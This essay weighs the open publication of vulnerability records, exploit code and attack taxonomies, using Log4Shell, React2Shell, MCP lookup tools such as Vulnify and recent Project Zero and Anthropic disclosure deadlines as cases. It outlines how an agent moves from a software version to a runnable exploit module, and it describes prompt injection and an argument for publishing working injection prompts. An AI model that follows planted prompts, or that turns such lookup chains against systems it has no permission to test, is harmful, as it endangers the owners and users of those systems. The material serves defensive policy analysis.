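# Should attack taxonomies and exploit knowledge that AI agents can query be openly published?

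## What is published about software flaws, and how AI agents read it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do what its owner forbids. Researchers, software makers and government agencies publish numbered records of these flaws, along with fixes, explanations and, quite often, working attack code. They also publish catalogues of attackers' techniques. Defenders depend on this material, but attackers read it too, so security people have argued for decades over how much of it to publish and how soon. AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out tasks by running tools in a loop, have changed that debate. They can look up a flaw, find code that attacks it and run that code, and developers have begun to repackage the public material so that agents can search it directly.

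### One flaw, from report to repair

Log4j is a free component that logs what happens inside other programs, and developers have built it into thousands of them. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a new feature that unintentionally let attackers run their own code on a server if they could get text of their choosing into the log. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported this by email to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the project. The email included a proof of concept (PoC), which is code that triggers a vulnerability to show that it is real and often does little more. The flaw became known as Log4Shell, and the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reconstructed its history in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

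At this stage Log4Shell was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the maintainer does not yet know of or has not fixed. The usual course is an embargo, in which everyone who knows agrees to keep quiet until a fix is ready. Apache thought an embargo impractical for such widely used software and worked on the fix in public. It put the fix into its open code repository on 5 December and tagged a test version the next day, without a security advisory. On 9 December a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posted on WeChat a redacted screenshot of an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. Because the post analysed the test version, the Board thought it reasonable to guess that someone had found the flaw by reading the fix, but it could not verify this. Researchers use the term patch diffing for comparing software before and after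 a fix to work out what the flaw was.

Apache rushed out the fixed version on 10 December, along with the public record of the flaw. Log4Shell was now an N-day, a public vulnerability with a fix that some systems have not yet installed. One company saw a spike in scanning less than two hours after publication. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 exploitation attempts a second. Some of these came from researchers whose scans were hard to tell from attacks. The only activity the Board found from before 9 December lasted two days and looked like tests of the Alibaba engineer's own proof of concept.

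There was still the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation by a user. This gap has been long for Log4Shell. Nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j, so organisations first had to find it, and one federal department spent 33,000 hours on the response. The Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though it said no authoritative count exists, and it expected vulnerable copies to survive for perhaps a decade or more. In 2025, four years after Log4Shell was disclosed, about 13% of the year's nearly 300 million Log4j downloads from the main Java repository were still vulnerable versions, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025). Those roughly 40 million downloads don't show how many running servers are vulnerable, but a safe version was available each time.

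### A scale of published knowledge

Knowledge about a single flaw comes in several forms. The table orders them by how much work they leave for a would-be attacker, from most to least.

| What is public | What it contains | Who usually publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | The product's name, perhaps a hint of the severity | The maintainer, the finder, people on social media |
| The CVE record | An identifying number, the affected versions, a short description | A CVE Numbering Authority, often the maintainer |
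| The fix | The changed code, from which patch diffing can recover the flaw | The maintainer |
| A technical write-up | The cause of the flaw and how an attacker reaches it | The finder, security companies |
| A proof of concept | Code that triggers the flaw | Researchers, on GitHub or in Exploit-DB |
| A working exploit | Code that gains something, such as control of the machine | The same people in the same places |
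| A packaged tool | An exploit with its settings prepared, for an operator who need not understand it | Metasploit and similar frameworks |

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a shared numbering scheme that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same number. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, takes in CVE records and adds a severity score from 0 to 10 and a machine-readable list of affected products. NIST can no longer do this for every record. NIST (2026) reported that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and announced that from 15 April 2026 it would add these details only to priority records. Tenable lists the priorities as flaws that attackers are known to use, flaws in software that the federal government runs, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026)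 reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026) reports that NIST has also asked outside experts how AI might help repair the database. Meanwhile, many new records contain only what the organization that assigned the CVE number chose to write.

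The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue once there is confirmation that attackers are exploiting it. An entry gives defenders a reason to patch that flaw before thousands of others, without showing attackers how to exploit it.

Exploit-DB, an archive that the training company OffSec maintains, collects attack code from many authors. Metasploit, which the security company Rapid7 maintains, is a framework of ready-made modules for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. A lot of attack code is in neither collection and is on GitHub, where the quality is poor. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers curated more than 20,000 public exploits and analyses in 2025 and had already reviewed over 17,800 by mid-August 2026. Their most common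 reason for rejecting a GitHub repository was that it contained no exploit code. AI-written fakes are now routinely published for prominent flaws. A raw count of public proofs of concept (PoCs) therefore overstates how many an attacker can use.

React2Shell, a flaw in the web library React, went through most of this scale in two days. According to the maintainers' timeline (React, 2025), the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported it on 29 November 2025, and a fix existed by 1 December. The team spent the next two days working with hosting companies to put temporary protections in place. On 3 December they published the fix and the CVE record together, but held back the details until users had time to update. The fix was readable source code, and on the same day Schaumann (2025), in *CVE-2025-55182*, pointed a public security mailing list to the exact change.

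The first proofs of concept to circulate were fake. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, worried that a defender who tested a server with one might wrongly conclude that the server was safe. A genuine proof of concept began to circulate about 30 hours after the disclosure. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that this code was confirmed to work as an exploit on the afternoon of 4 December, and that Davidson's own code, a Metasploit module and the CISA listing followed on 5 December. Davidson's full write-up came later still, so the scale ranks knowledge by usability but is a poor guide to the order in which it appears. The distinction between a proof of concept and a working exploit is also blurred in practice, since Rapid7 described the code of 4 December as both.

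By 8 December, Rapid7's honeypots, decoy machines that attract attacks, had recorded attempts that combined the technique from the 4 December code with new, malicious payloads. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes a case in Japan where several attackers used the flaw within a short time and the affected systems included a website. The honeypot match is good evidence that attackers used the published technique, but one case cannot show how long they would have needed without it.

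### Catalogues of techniques and types of flaw

An attack taxonomy is an organised catalogue of attack techniques or types of flaw. It does not fit on the scale above because its entries do not identify flaws in particular products.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws by the programming mistake behind them. CWE-502, for example, is "deserialization of untrusted data", which means that a program rebuilds objects from data a stranger sent, without properly checking it. One example is ToolShell, a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint that attackers exploited on a large scale in 2025. React2Shell came from the same kind of mistake in unrelated code. Programmers can use CWE to learn which mistakes to avoid, and flaw-hunters can use it to learn what to look for, but it doesn't show them where the mistakes are in a given program.

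MITRE ATT&CK, from the US non-profit MITRE, describes how attackers behave. Its tactics are an attacker's aims, such as keeping a foothold in a network, and its techniques are the ways to achieve them. For each technique, it also lists groups seen using it, their malware, and measures that help against it. Much of this concerns what attackers do after a break-in. Patches don't make it obsolete, because attackers often use functions that administrators need every day. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE body that works with member companies, calls a technique "ambiguous" when its observable traces are not enough to tell whether the intent was malicious. To detect such techniques, the Center starts with the ATT&CK page, which lists the kinds of data that would show the behaviour. It then finds the specific log sources that record those data and checks them against public collections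 of detection rules such as Sigma.

ATLAS is MITRE's equivalent for attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions that hijack a company's chatbot. MITRE now updates it monthly. The phase of its continuing Secure AI project that ended with the April 2026 release added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. According to the Center, MITRE also plans an AI agent that will use a searchable graph of the ATLAS data.

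### What "agent-queryable" adds

Nearly everything described so far was on the open web before anyone built an AI agent. Making it agent-queryable means also offering it in a form that an agent can search and use directly, which involves three pieces of engineering.

MITRE publishes ATT&CK in a machine-readable format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which stores each technique, group and piece of malware as a separate object with labelled links between them. A program can follow the links from a group to the techniques it uses without interpreting a paragraph of English. The NVD has a programming interface, so a program can send it a CVE number, for example, and get back the structured record. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an agent call outside tools. An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and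 the inputs it needs. The agent picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the server runs the query, and the result goes back into the text the model is working from.

Language models are trained on much of this material but don't recall it reliably. The developer lidless-labs built *mitre-mcp*, an ATT&CK server for security analysts, because models answering from memory produce outdated or invented technique numbers.

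Vulnify, from the security consultancy TrustedSec, does the same job for individual flaws. Its developer, McGrath (2026), says in *Vulnify* that agents searching the web for flaws were slow and unpredictable, and ended up reading marketing pages to find a score that was already in a database. Querying the official sources live was little better. The NVD allows about five requests every 30 seconds without a key, and the eight feeds McGrath wanted had different structures and shared only the CVE number. Vulnify combines the feeds once, offline, into a single database that agents can query with seven tools. The version McGrath demonstrated held 347,248 CVE records, of which 1,593, fewer than one in 200, were in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

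Suppose an agent has found a server that runs an old version of Log4j. In outline, the look-up goes like this:

1. **From version to flaws.** The agent asks for the CVE records of the product and compares its version with the affected ranges. In July 2026 Vulnify stored these ranges, but its version-matching tool had not shipped, so the agent had to make the comparison itself. That is easy to get wrong, because a plain text sort puts version 1.10 before 1.9.
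2. **From flaw to urgency.** The record for Log4Shell shows that CISA listed it on 10 December 2021. It also includes a score from EPSS, a statistical forecast, which puts the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days at 0.944.
3. **From flaw to attack code.** One more call returns 52 items with their addresses: five Metasploit modules, three Exploit-DB entries and 44 templates for Nuclei, a scanner that tests whether a live machine is vulnerable.
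4. **From flaw to technique and detection.** Vulnify's record includes the CWE type but no ATT&CK technique, so the agent has to supply that link. Here it would be "Exploit Public-Facing Application". An ATT&CK server then returns the description, the groups known to use the technique and the mitigations.

These tools are weakest at the last step. Montimage's *mitre-mcp* has nine tools, covering techniques, groups, malware, mitigations and similar topics, but none for detections. The lidless-labs server also covers data sources and connects to the systems that receive a defender's alerts, so an agent can start from an alert and work back to the technique. Another project, *MITRE ATT&CK MCP Server*, can map the techniques that an organisation cannot yet detect. Working in the attacking direction is easier. McGrath, who builds agents for penetration testing, asked which Fortinet flaw in CISA's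 catalogue was most likely to be exploited and whether Metasploit had a module for it. Two calls returned "a prioritized target and a runnable module path".

To guard against false confidence, Vulnify distinguishes flaws that no source has checked for exploits from those where a source checked and found none. It also marks whether a link to attack code came from a structured field or from free text, though neither mark shows that the code works.

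All eight of Vulnify's feeds were already public, so it discloses no previously secret flaw or exploit. It saves the work of finding and combining the feeds, but anyone could build a similar database from them. MCP is optional, since McGrath calls the database directly from ordinary Python code in a larger system. Experiments are needed to measure how much more an agent can achieve with such a look-up than without one.

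## The case for open publication

Public archives of attack code grew out of a dispute between researchers and software makers. In the late 1980s, people who found a flaw reported it privately to the vendor or to CERT, a coordination centre that opened in 1988. CERT checked the report, alerted the vendor and published the details once there was a fix. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) explained in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that this worked badly because a vendor could avoid publication by not writing a fix. Many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish, or smeared researchers who had published, even without the details.

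Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, let researchers bypass vendors. Its welcome message to new subscribers (Bugtraq, 1995) described the list as a place for detailed discussion of holes in Unix systems, including how to exploit and fix them. On taking over as moderator, aleph1 (1996) posted a longer version in *BUGTRAQ IS BACK*, which listed exploit programs, patches and subscribers' experiences with vendors as on topic.

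The practice became known as full disclosure, which strictly means publishing every detail at once, whether or not a fix exists. Its best-known defenders asked for something milder. Rauch, whose company SecurityFocus ran Bugtraq by then, wrote in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999) that many people told the vendor before they posted, and that the list encouraged this. Schneier insisted that researchers keep the power to set the publication date, but wanted them to give the vendor a few weeks' warning and then publish regardless of what the vendor had done.

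### Publicity puts pressure on vendors

In his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier put the argument in economic terms. A flaw mostly hurts the vendor's customers, so the vendor pays for a fix that benefits other people, but bad press hurts the vendor itself. By Schneier's account, vendors ignored private reports and dismissed flaws as "theoretical" when researchers announced them without details. They began to fix flaws only when researchers published the full details.

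In 2001, for example, Niels Ferguson found a flaw in HDCP, Intel's encryption for digital video, but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the flaw theoretical and maintained that the system was secure, so customers had to decide whom to trust.

Publication also helps attackers, so the case for it depends on whether it shortens the period of danger enough to outweigh the added risk. Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, described this trade-off using a "window of exposure", a graph of the danger from a flaw over time until users have installed the fix. The total risk is the area under the curve. Secrecy keeps the curve low if it holds, while publication raises the curve but should make it end sooner.

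The argument for publication is strong when a vendor is slow to act on private reports, but weak when it acts on them promptly. Suppose, for illustration, that publication triples the danger each week until the flaw is fixed. If it also cuts the time to a fix from a year to a month, the total danger falls to a quarter of what it would have been. But if the vendor would have needed only six weeks, and publication cuts that to four, the total danger doubles.

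By 2001 Schneier thought that about eight years of experience had settled the matter, because vendors had gone from belittling flaws to fixing them quickly. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, had already warned in an early Bugtraq thread, *8lgm-Advisory-14* (1994), that a patch that follows a disclosure is not necessarily a result of it. He agreed that most vendors could do better, but thought that many people on the list preferred extortion to encouragement. Researchers later measured how vendors respond to publicity, which gives better evidence than either man had.

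Putting pressure on vendors may not require full publication. *"Faux" Disclosure*, a 2006 reply to Schneier on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argues that the threat of disclosure moves vendors, rather than disclosure without a remedy. Schneier came close to agreeing a year later, when he accepted that giving vendors a head start was a good idea, but only "as long as full disclosure is the threat". A deadline that vendors believe in would then supply most of the pressure. Exploit code can still matter when a vendor denies the flaw. By the day of the fix, though, the vendor has usually admitted the flaw, and a working exploit can put pressure only on users who are slow to install the fix.

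### Attackers may know already

Secrecy protects users only if the person who reports a flaw is the first to find it. Rauch thought the reporter was often not the first, and that attackers sometimes had exploits for months or years before the vendor learned of the flaw. HD Moore, who created the Metasploit framework, told Computerwoche in 2006 that when he found a flaw, he had to assume someone else had already found it. He named three serious flaws, in Windows, the Apache web server and the code-management tool CVS, that became public only after someone caught an attacker using them.

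Rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw, has a long history. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) gives the example of a Windows flaw from 2009 that at least six parties found separately. But all six were researchers who reported it. Examples like this show that several parties can know about the same undisclosed flaw, but not how often one of them is a criminal.

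AI has made this argument much more pressing for the people who maintain open-source software. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026), Stanley gave a maintainer's reasons for handling AI-found flaws in public from the start. The flood of reports was causing accidents that broke embargoes early, developers were pasting embargoed reports into public AI services for help with fixes, and a public report could draw on the whole community rather than a few exhausted coordinators. Stanley also passed on colleagues' objection that AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find the same flaw with one is like saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. For now, Stanley settled for reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

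The Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau (2026) argued in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that embargoes now work against security, because users stay exposed to anyone who finds the same problem while the maintainers wait. In May the kernel project adopted guidance that Tarreau had drafted. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, people reporting bugs should treat AI-assisted findings as public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

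Yet the same guidance asks reporters to mention that they have a proof of concept without posting it, and to send it privately if a maintainer asks. Tarreau also strips unneeded details from the notes that accompany his fixes. So even developers who have given up on keeping flaws secret still hold back exploit code. Disclosing the flaw while withholding the code is consistent, because someone who finds the same bug on the same day still has to turn it into an attack.

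That step can be quick for a skilled person. Hyunwoo Kim reported the kernel flaw Dirty Frag privately in 2026, with an embargo planned. According to Jericho, another researcher with no inside knowledge saw the fix in the public source code, worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and published it on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. Kim then posted a working exploit too, on the grounds that the flaw was already public. Skilled readers could already learn what they needed from the fix, but the two posts made the flaw usable by people who could not have understood the fix.

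Jericho expects AI tools to increase the number of skilled readers, and cites a test by the security company Aisle. Aisle gave eight small, cheap models the code around a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, and all eight spotted it. But Aisle had already selected the relevant code, and knowing where to look is a large part of finding a flaw.

### Users can act only on what they know

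Someone who knows about an unpatched flaw can apply a workaround, watch for attacks or buy a different product. Rauch thought it better to know about an unpatched problem than to be exposed without knowing. Published attack details also help administrators who have no budget. McClure and Scambray, who co-wrote the handbook *Hacking Exposed*, reported in their column *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack* (2000) that many readers had used such details to get their chief information officers to take a flaw seriously.

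On this view, open publication also benefits buyers. Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, argued that companies make their products only as secure as customers know to ask for. He praised a Dutch court for finding that the chipmaker NXP's losses came from selling a flawed chip, not from the article that exposed it.

This is a good argument for publishing records, explanations and workarounds, but less often for publishing exploit code. An administrator deciding whether to switch off a feature needs to know which versions are affected and what an attacker could do with them, and can usually learn both without running an attack.

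The security researcher Michael Bargury applied the argument to AI agents in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025). In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that an agent reads and then obeys. AI companies ask researchers to report successful injections privately, as they would a software flaw. Bargury objects that nobody can fix prompt injection. He argues that if a company blocks one prompt, another that works will turn up, often the same day, so calling the problem fixed misleads users. He wants researchers to publish successful prompts so that organisations can see what they risk by giving an agent more power.

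Bargury's post makes a narrower case than its title, which sounds like a call to publish everything. He keeps vulnerability disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can correct. His argument for publication depends on there being no fix, and most of the flaws in the CVE records can be fixed. His comparison with malware also supports less than he asks for. Defenders share new malware at once, he writes, "or rather its hash". A hash is a short fingerprint that lets a defender recognise a file but not rebuild it, whereas publishing a prompt gives readers the attack itself.

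### Public attack code as raw material for defence

Moore built Metasploit for practical reasons. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalls that in 2003 he worked for a small consulting firm whose penetration testers depended on open-source and half-underground tools. Most public exploits were useless for professional work because they used fixed memory addresses and did not state the limits within which they would run. Moore rewrote exploits to a common design and released the first version, containing 11 exploits, that October.

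By 2006 he could list several kinds of Metasploit user. Network administrators ran it to justify installing a patch, and developers ran it to check that their patches worked. Security consultancies used it in penetration tests, and every major security vendor, he said, tested its products with the project's tools. In *Publishing exploit code*, Morales (2005), an administrator with a US Navy address, wrote that he also needed exploit code, because he took nobody's word that a hole was closed and had no other way to check.

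*Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a blog post from Johannes Kepler University in Austria, makes a fuller version of this argument. The writer builds defences and lacks the skill to turn even a detailed description into a complete proof of concept, so a published one is a free test. If the code works, the system is vulnerable, though a failure doesn't prove the vulnerability is fixed, since some other change to the system may have stopped the code. People who design operating systems and compilers can also study several exploits, see what they have in common and build a defence that makes the next one harder.

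Rauch claimed in 1999 that open discussion had taught programmers to avoid buffer overruns, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, and that new exploits had slowed to a trickle. This was far too hopeful. The Code Red worm spread through a buffer overrun two years later, and programmers still make the mistake.

In June 2026 Douglas McKee, who directs vulnerability intelligence at Rapid7, updated the argument in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He accepts that attackers can use a language model to understand or modify published code. But defenders have the same models, and a security company can now give one a proof of concept and within seconds get detection rules that people used to write by hand. He argues that without public code, defenders face attacks they cannot test against.

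McKee gives no measurements, and his employer sells products built on Metasploit. The speed he describes may well be real, but a rule protects nobody until someone has checked and installed it, and the security companies that write the rules could get the code privately. Andrew Jaquith, a security analyst, made a similar point about testing in a comment on Securosis' *A Question* (2008). He quoted a senior security manager at a large investment bank who did not want exploits made public but needed ways to check the bank's systems, and Jaquith saw no conflict between the two.

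Supporters of open publication also disagree about timing. The JKU writer wants full proofs of concept published in the vast majority of cases, but only after the vendor has had notice and everyone has had reasonable time to patch, with 90 days as a workable norm for software. Moore's policy for Metasploit was much bolder. In Threatpost's 2010 *Q&A*, he said that it could include an exploit for any public vulnerability, even with no patch available, so that users could test their defences against any public threat. He counted a flaw as public if attackers were using it, or if the details or the patch were out, so a working exploit could appear on the day of the fix.

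### Closed access favours those who can pay

The last argument for openness concerns those who, unlike a large bank, can't buy their tests from a specialist. In 2001, CERT gave vendors 45 days before publishing but told its paying subscribers at once, and Microsoft was proposing a 30-day period of secrecy. Schneier, writing that year, liked the idea of a delay but distrusted the "special insider group" it would create. He had written the year before that everyone would be much worse off if only a privileged few had the information.

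MITRE gives similar reasons for keeping ATT&CK free. The catalogue began in 2013 in a research project on detecting intruders already inside a network, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Adam Pennington, who leads ATT&CK, recalls in MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense* that it was a spreadsheet, written so that the teams playing attacker and defender in exercises could talk to each other. MITRE released it in 2015, hoping others would use it and report back what they saw. Few did at first, but defenders in more than 190 countries now use it, and a worldwide community contributes its contents. MITRE adds that a thorough defence takes time and money that many organisations do not have. In 2023 Pennington said his team was trying to make the catalogue more accessible to smaller and less-resourced organisations.

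These reasons are strong for a catalogue of techniques. A closed ATT&CK would lose many of its contributors and keep little from attackers, because it draws mainly on public reports of what they have already done. Secrecy could still have a small benefit, because one criminal group can learn from an entry about another, and because MITRE also draws on published research into new techniques, since attackers often adopt those quickly.

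The same case is harder to make for exploit code. A small organisation with no security staff gains nothing from raw attack code that only an expert can run. Moore understood this, and in Dark Reading's *HD Moore Unplugged* he described plans for a friendlier Metasploit that any administrator could use, but making a tool easier for untrained administrators also makes it easier for untrained attackers.

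### Arming people who could not have built the exploit

Critics of open publication have made this argument since Bugtraq's early days. In 1994 Spafford wrote that all the exploit scripts he remembered seeing in the previous 18 months had come from the list, including every one captured from "clumsy crackers". That shows that unskilled intruders relied on Bugtraq, although skilled ones may have avoided capture. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and listed five worms and similar programs, including Code Red, that were written after researchers had shown how the flaws worked. Russ Cooper, moderator of a Windows security list, told Buckley that published detail had made Code Red's successor more virulent. Jaquith linked the release of a Metasploit module to scans of a particular network port. Spafford's point about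 pigeons also weakens the critics' evidence, because an attack that follows a publication may have been coming anyway.

Schneier acknowledged the harm. He wrote in 2001 that software separates skill from ability, because anyone can use a tool once someone has written it, and that this raises the danger "by orders of magnitude". When Culp compared publication to shouting "Fire" in a crowded theatre, Schneier replied that there really is a fire. That is a fair answer to the charge that researchers create the danger, but it doesn't address the charge that they spread it.

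Rauch and McKee answered the objection more directly. Rauch conceded that attackers might have broken into fewer machines without publication, but doubted that anyone would have noticed the break-ins that still occurred. He pointed to a recent flaw in Microsoft's web server that had a public exploit. Millions of machines were vulnerable, but attackers hit relatively few. McKee, in SC Media, conceded that unskilled attackers running other people's code make exploitation more likely, but considered it far more dangerous when capable attackers use exploits they wrote themselves against defenders who have never seen the code.

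This reply is convincing for a ministry or a defence contractor, which capable attackers will target anyway. It is weaker for a small firm or a school, where the most likely intruder may be someone running code written by others. The movement opposes closed access for the sake of these same poorly funded defenders.

Schneier favoured publishing demonstration code but agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible, "and possibly criminal". He admitted that the line between the two was hard to find. Critics had vilified Dan Farmer for writing SATAN, an early program that scanned networks for weaknesses, and a few years later companies were selling similar products. When in doubt, Schneier preferred to publish. McKee ends by asking for a "middle ground" without saying where it lies.

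The reply divides attackers into those who can write exploits and those who can only run them, and AI agents complicate that division. If an agent can write an exploit from the fix alone, its user joins the first group, and withholding exploit code achieves little. But an agent that can only repair and run somebody else's code makes each publication more useful to an unskilled attacker than it was when Moore released Metasploit.

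## The case for publishing after a delay, and the dispute over its length

Most researchers who find a flaw today practise coordinated disclosure, telling the maintainer first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. Schneier had asked for much the same thing, a few weeks' warning backed by the threat to publish. Researchers and vendors have argued about the length of the delay ever since. Some open-source maintainers now doubt that publication should be delayed at all when a flaw is found with AI.

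### From 45 days to 90

In 2000 a security consultant known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, one of the first sets of rules for reporting flaws to vendors. It gave a vendor five working days to reply, rather than to fix the flaw. If the vendor stayed silent or broke off contact, the researcher would publish. A vendor that kept in touch could get more time by giving good reasons, and the researcher was supposed to help reproduce the flaw and work out a fix. The threat of publication therefore put pressure on vendors that ignored reports, but a responsive vendor could still take months to fix a flaw.

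CERT, by then called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), set a firmer deadline the same year. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October the centre would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch or workaround existed. Schneier's main complaint about CERT had been that vendors could delay publication by not writing a fix, and the new policy ended that. According to ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000), CERT/CC would still not publish exploit code, and Hernan described an industry "moving away from polar extremes".

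Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thought 45 days was far too long. "The bad guys don't need 45 days," he told Government Technology, though he sympathised with CERT/CC because any deadline would annoy one camp or the other. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day delay, but allows earlier or later publication if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or fixing it requires changing an established standard.

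CERT/CC also helped to popularise the loaded word "responsible". In a statement quoted by Route Fifty (2000), it argued that without "responsible, qualified disclosure" people who discover flaws often feel they have to publish to coerce the vendor. "Responsible disclosure" became the usual name for telling the vendor first. Many researchers disliked the term because it made anyone who published on other terms irresponsible by definition, but implied no criticism of a vendor that left a report unaddressed for a year. Microsoft, which had long used the phrase, switched in 2010 to "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", which describes the procedure without implying that people who decline to follow it are irresponsible.

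Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, started in 2014 with a 90-day deadline, which was twice as long as CERT/CC's, but the team enforced it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. In 2021 it adopted a "90 + 30" rule, under which a vendor that fixed a flaw within 90 days got another 30 days after the fix before Project Zero published the details. Silvanovich (2026) recalls in *Policy and Disclosure* that the aim was to encourage faster patching while giving vendors time to get the patches to users.

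### What each delay assumes

The 2021 rule set one delay before the fix and another after it. Before the fix, the finder keeps the flaw secret so that the maintainer can work without attackers knowing about it. This is worthwhile only if others rarely find the same flaw independently. After the fix, the finder withholds the details while users install it. This helps only if attackers take a long time to turn the fix into an exploit, because they can find the flaw by comparing the code before and after the patch (patch diffing).

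Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) attributes the old, long deadlines to two beliefs, that people write and test fixes slowly and that independent rediscovery is unlikely. If both hold, a three-month delay does little harm apart from leaving users without a warning. Anthropic rejects both, because models can now help write fixes and it is seeing more rediscovery as they improve. Project Zero also says AI has raised the risk that several parties, some of them malicious, will find the same bug. Neither organisation published a rediscovery rate with its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether 30 days is a better deadline than 45.

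### Project Zero fixes the date

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced "90 + 30" with a policy it calls "Full X", under which it publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. X is 90 for now and drops to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days for patch rollout and the grace period vendors could request when a fix was nearly ready.

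Part of the reason is workload. Silvanovich writes that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the old rule, the publication date depended on whether the vendor had fixed the bug, and the two sides often exchanged several messages before they agreed. Agreement is especially hard when the code runs only on the vendor's own servers, or when the vendor has temporarily switched off a feature rather than repaired it. Project Zero will still say whether a bug is fixed, but the date no longer depends on the answer, so both sides can automate the process.

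A few exceptions remain. Flaws that attackers are already using fall under a separate Google policy. Project Zero will publish early if the vendor asks, and may do so if somebody else has already made the details public. It will also still grant rare extensions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

Project Zero asked the vendors that receive most of its reports why it should wait until 2028 to cut its deadline to 30 days if a flaw reported today is so much more dangerous than one reported a year ago. Their main worry was that an immediate change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still speeding up their processes. They also feared that a very short deadline would make vendors fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones reported by others, and that vendors with no hope of meeting it would stop trying. Silvanovich accepted that secrecy still has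 some short-term value, even as attackers become more likely to find the flaw during an embargo.

The phased schedule addresses the first and last worries well. It does less about queue-jumping, which happens because one finder has a stricter deadline than the others. That will be just as much of a problem in 2028 unless other finders have moved to 30 days by then.

### Anthropic keeps a delay after the patch

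Anthropic announced its own change three days later. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will disclose high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, instead of 90 for both. If a maintainer doesn't reply, it will aim to call in an outside coordinator after 15 days rather than 30. It will wait 30 days after a patch is available before releasing full technical details, down from 45. The limit for flaws under active attack stays at seven days.

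The table shows what the different rules mean for a serious flaw, counting in days from the report.

| Vendor releases the fix | Details public: Project Zero, 2021 rule | Project Zero now | Project Zero from January 2028 | Anthropic from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 40 |
| Day 25 | Day 55 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 55 |
| Not before the deadline | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

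Project Zero's new policy is at first more lenient than the old one for vendors that fix bugs quickly. A company that releases a fix on day 10 now has 80 days to distribute it before the details are published, up from 30 under the old policy. In 2028 it will have 20 days, and a company that needs 29 days to write the fix will have one. A fixed publication date therefore rewards speed, because each day a vendor saves on the fix gives its users another day to install it. Anthropic uses the arrangement Project Zero has given up, in which users get 30 days whether the fix came early or just before the deadline.

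Silvanovich argues that this second delay no longer protects anyone. AI lets attackers work out a bug from its patch so fast that assuming no time between patch and exploit is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of their behaviour. Withholding the write-up therefore gives users a false sense of secrecy. Silvanovich would rather vendors shorten the patch gap by distributing fixes faster, or protect users in some other way in the meantime.

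Anthropic's only stated reason for keeping a delay at this point is to strike the right balance for defenders, but other reasons are plausible. Attackers differ in skill and patience, and a full write-up saves them work even when the patch is public. Some fixes also have to pass through several parties before they reach users, as the long search for copies of Log4j showed.

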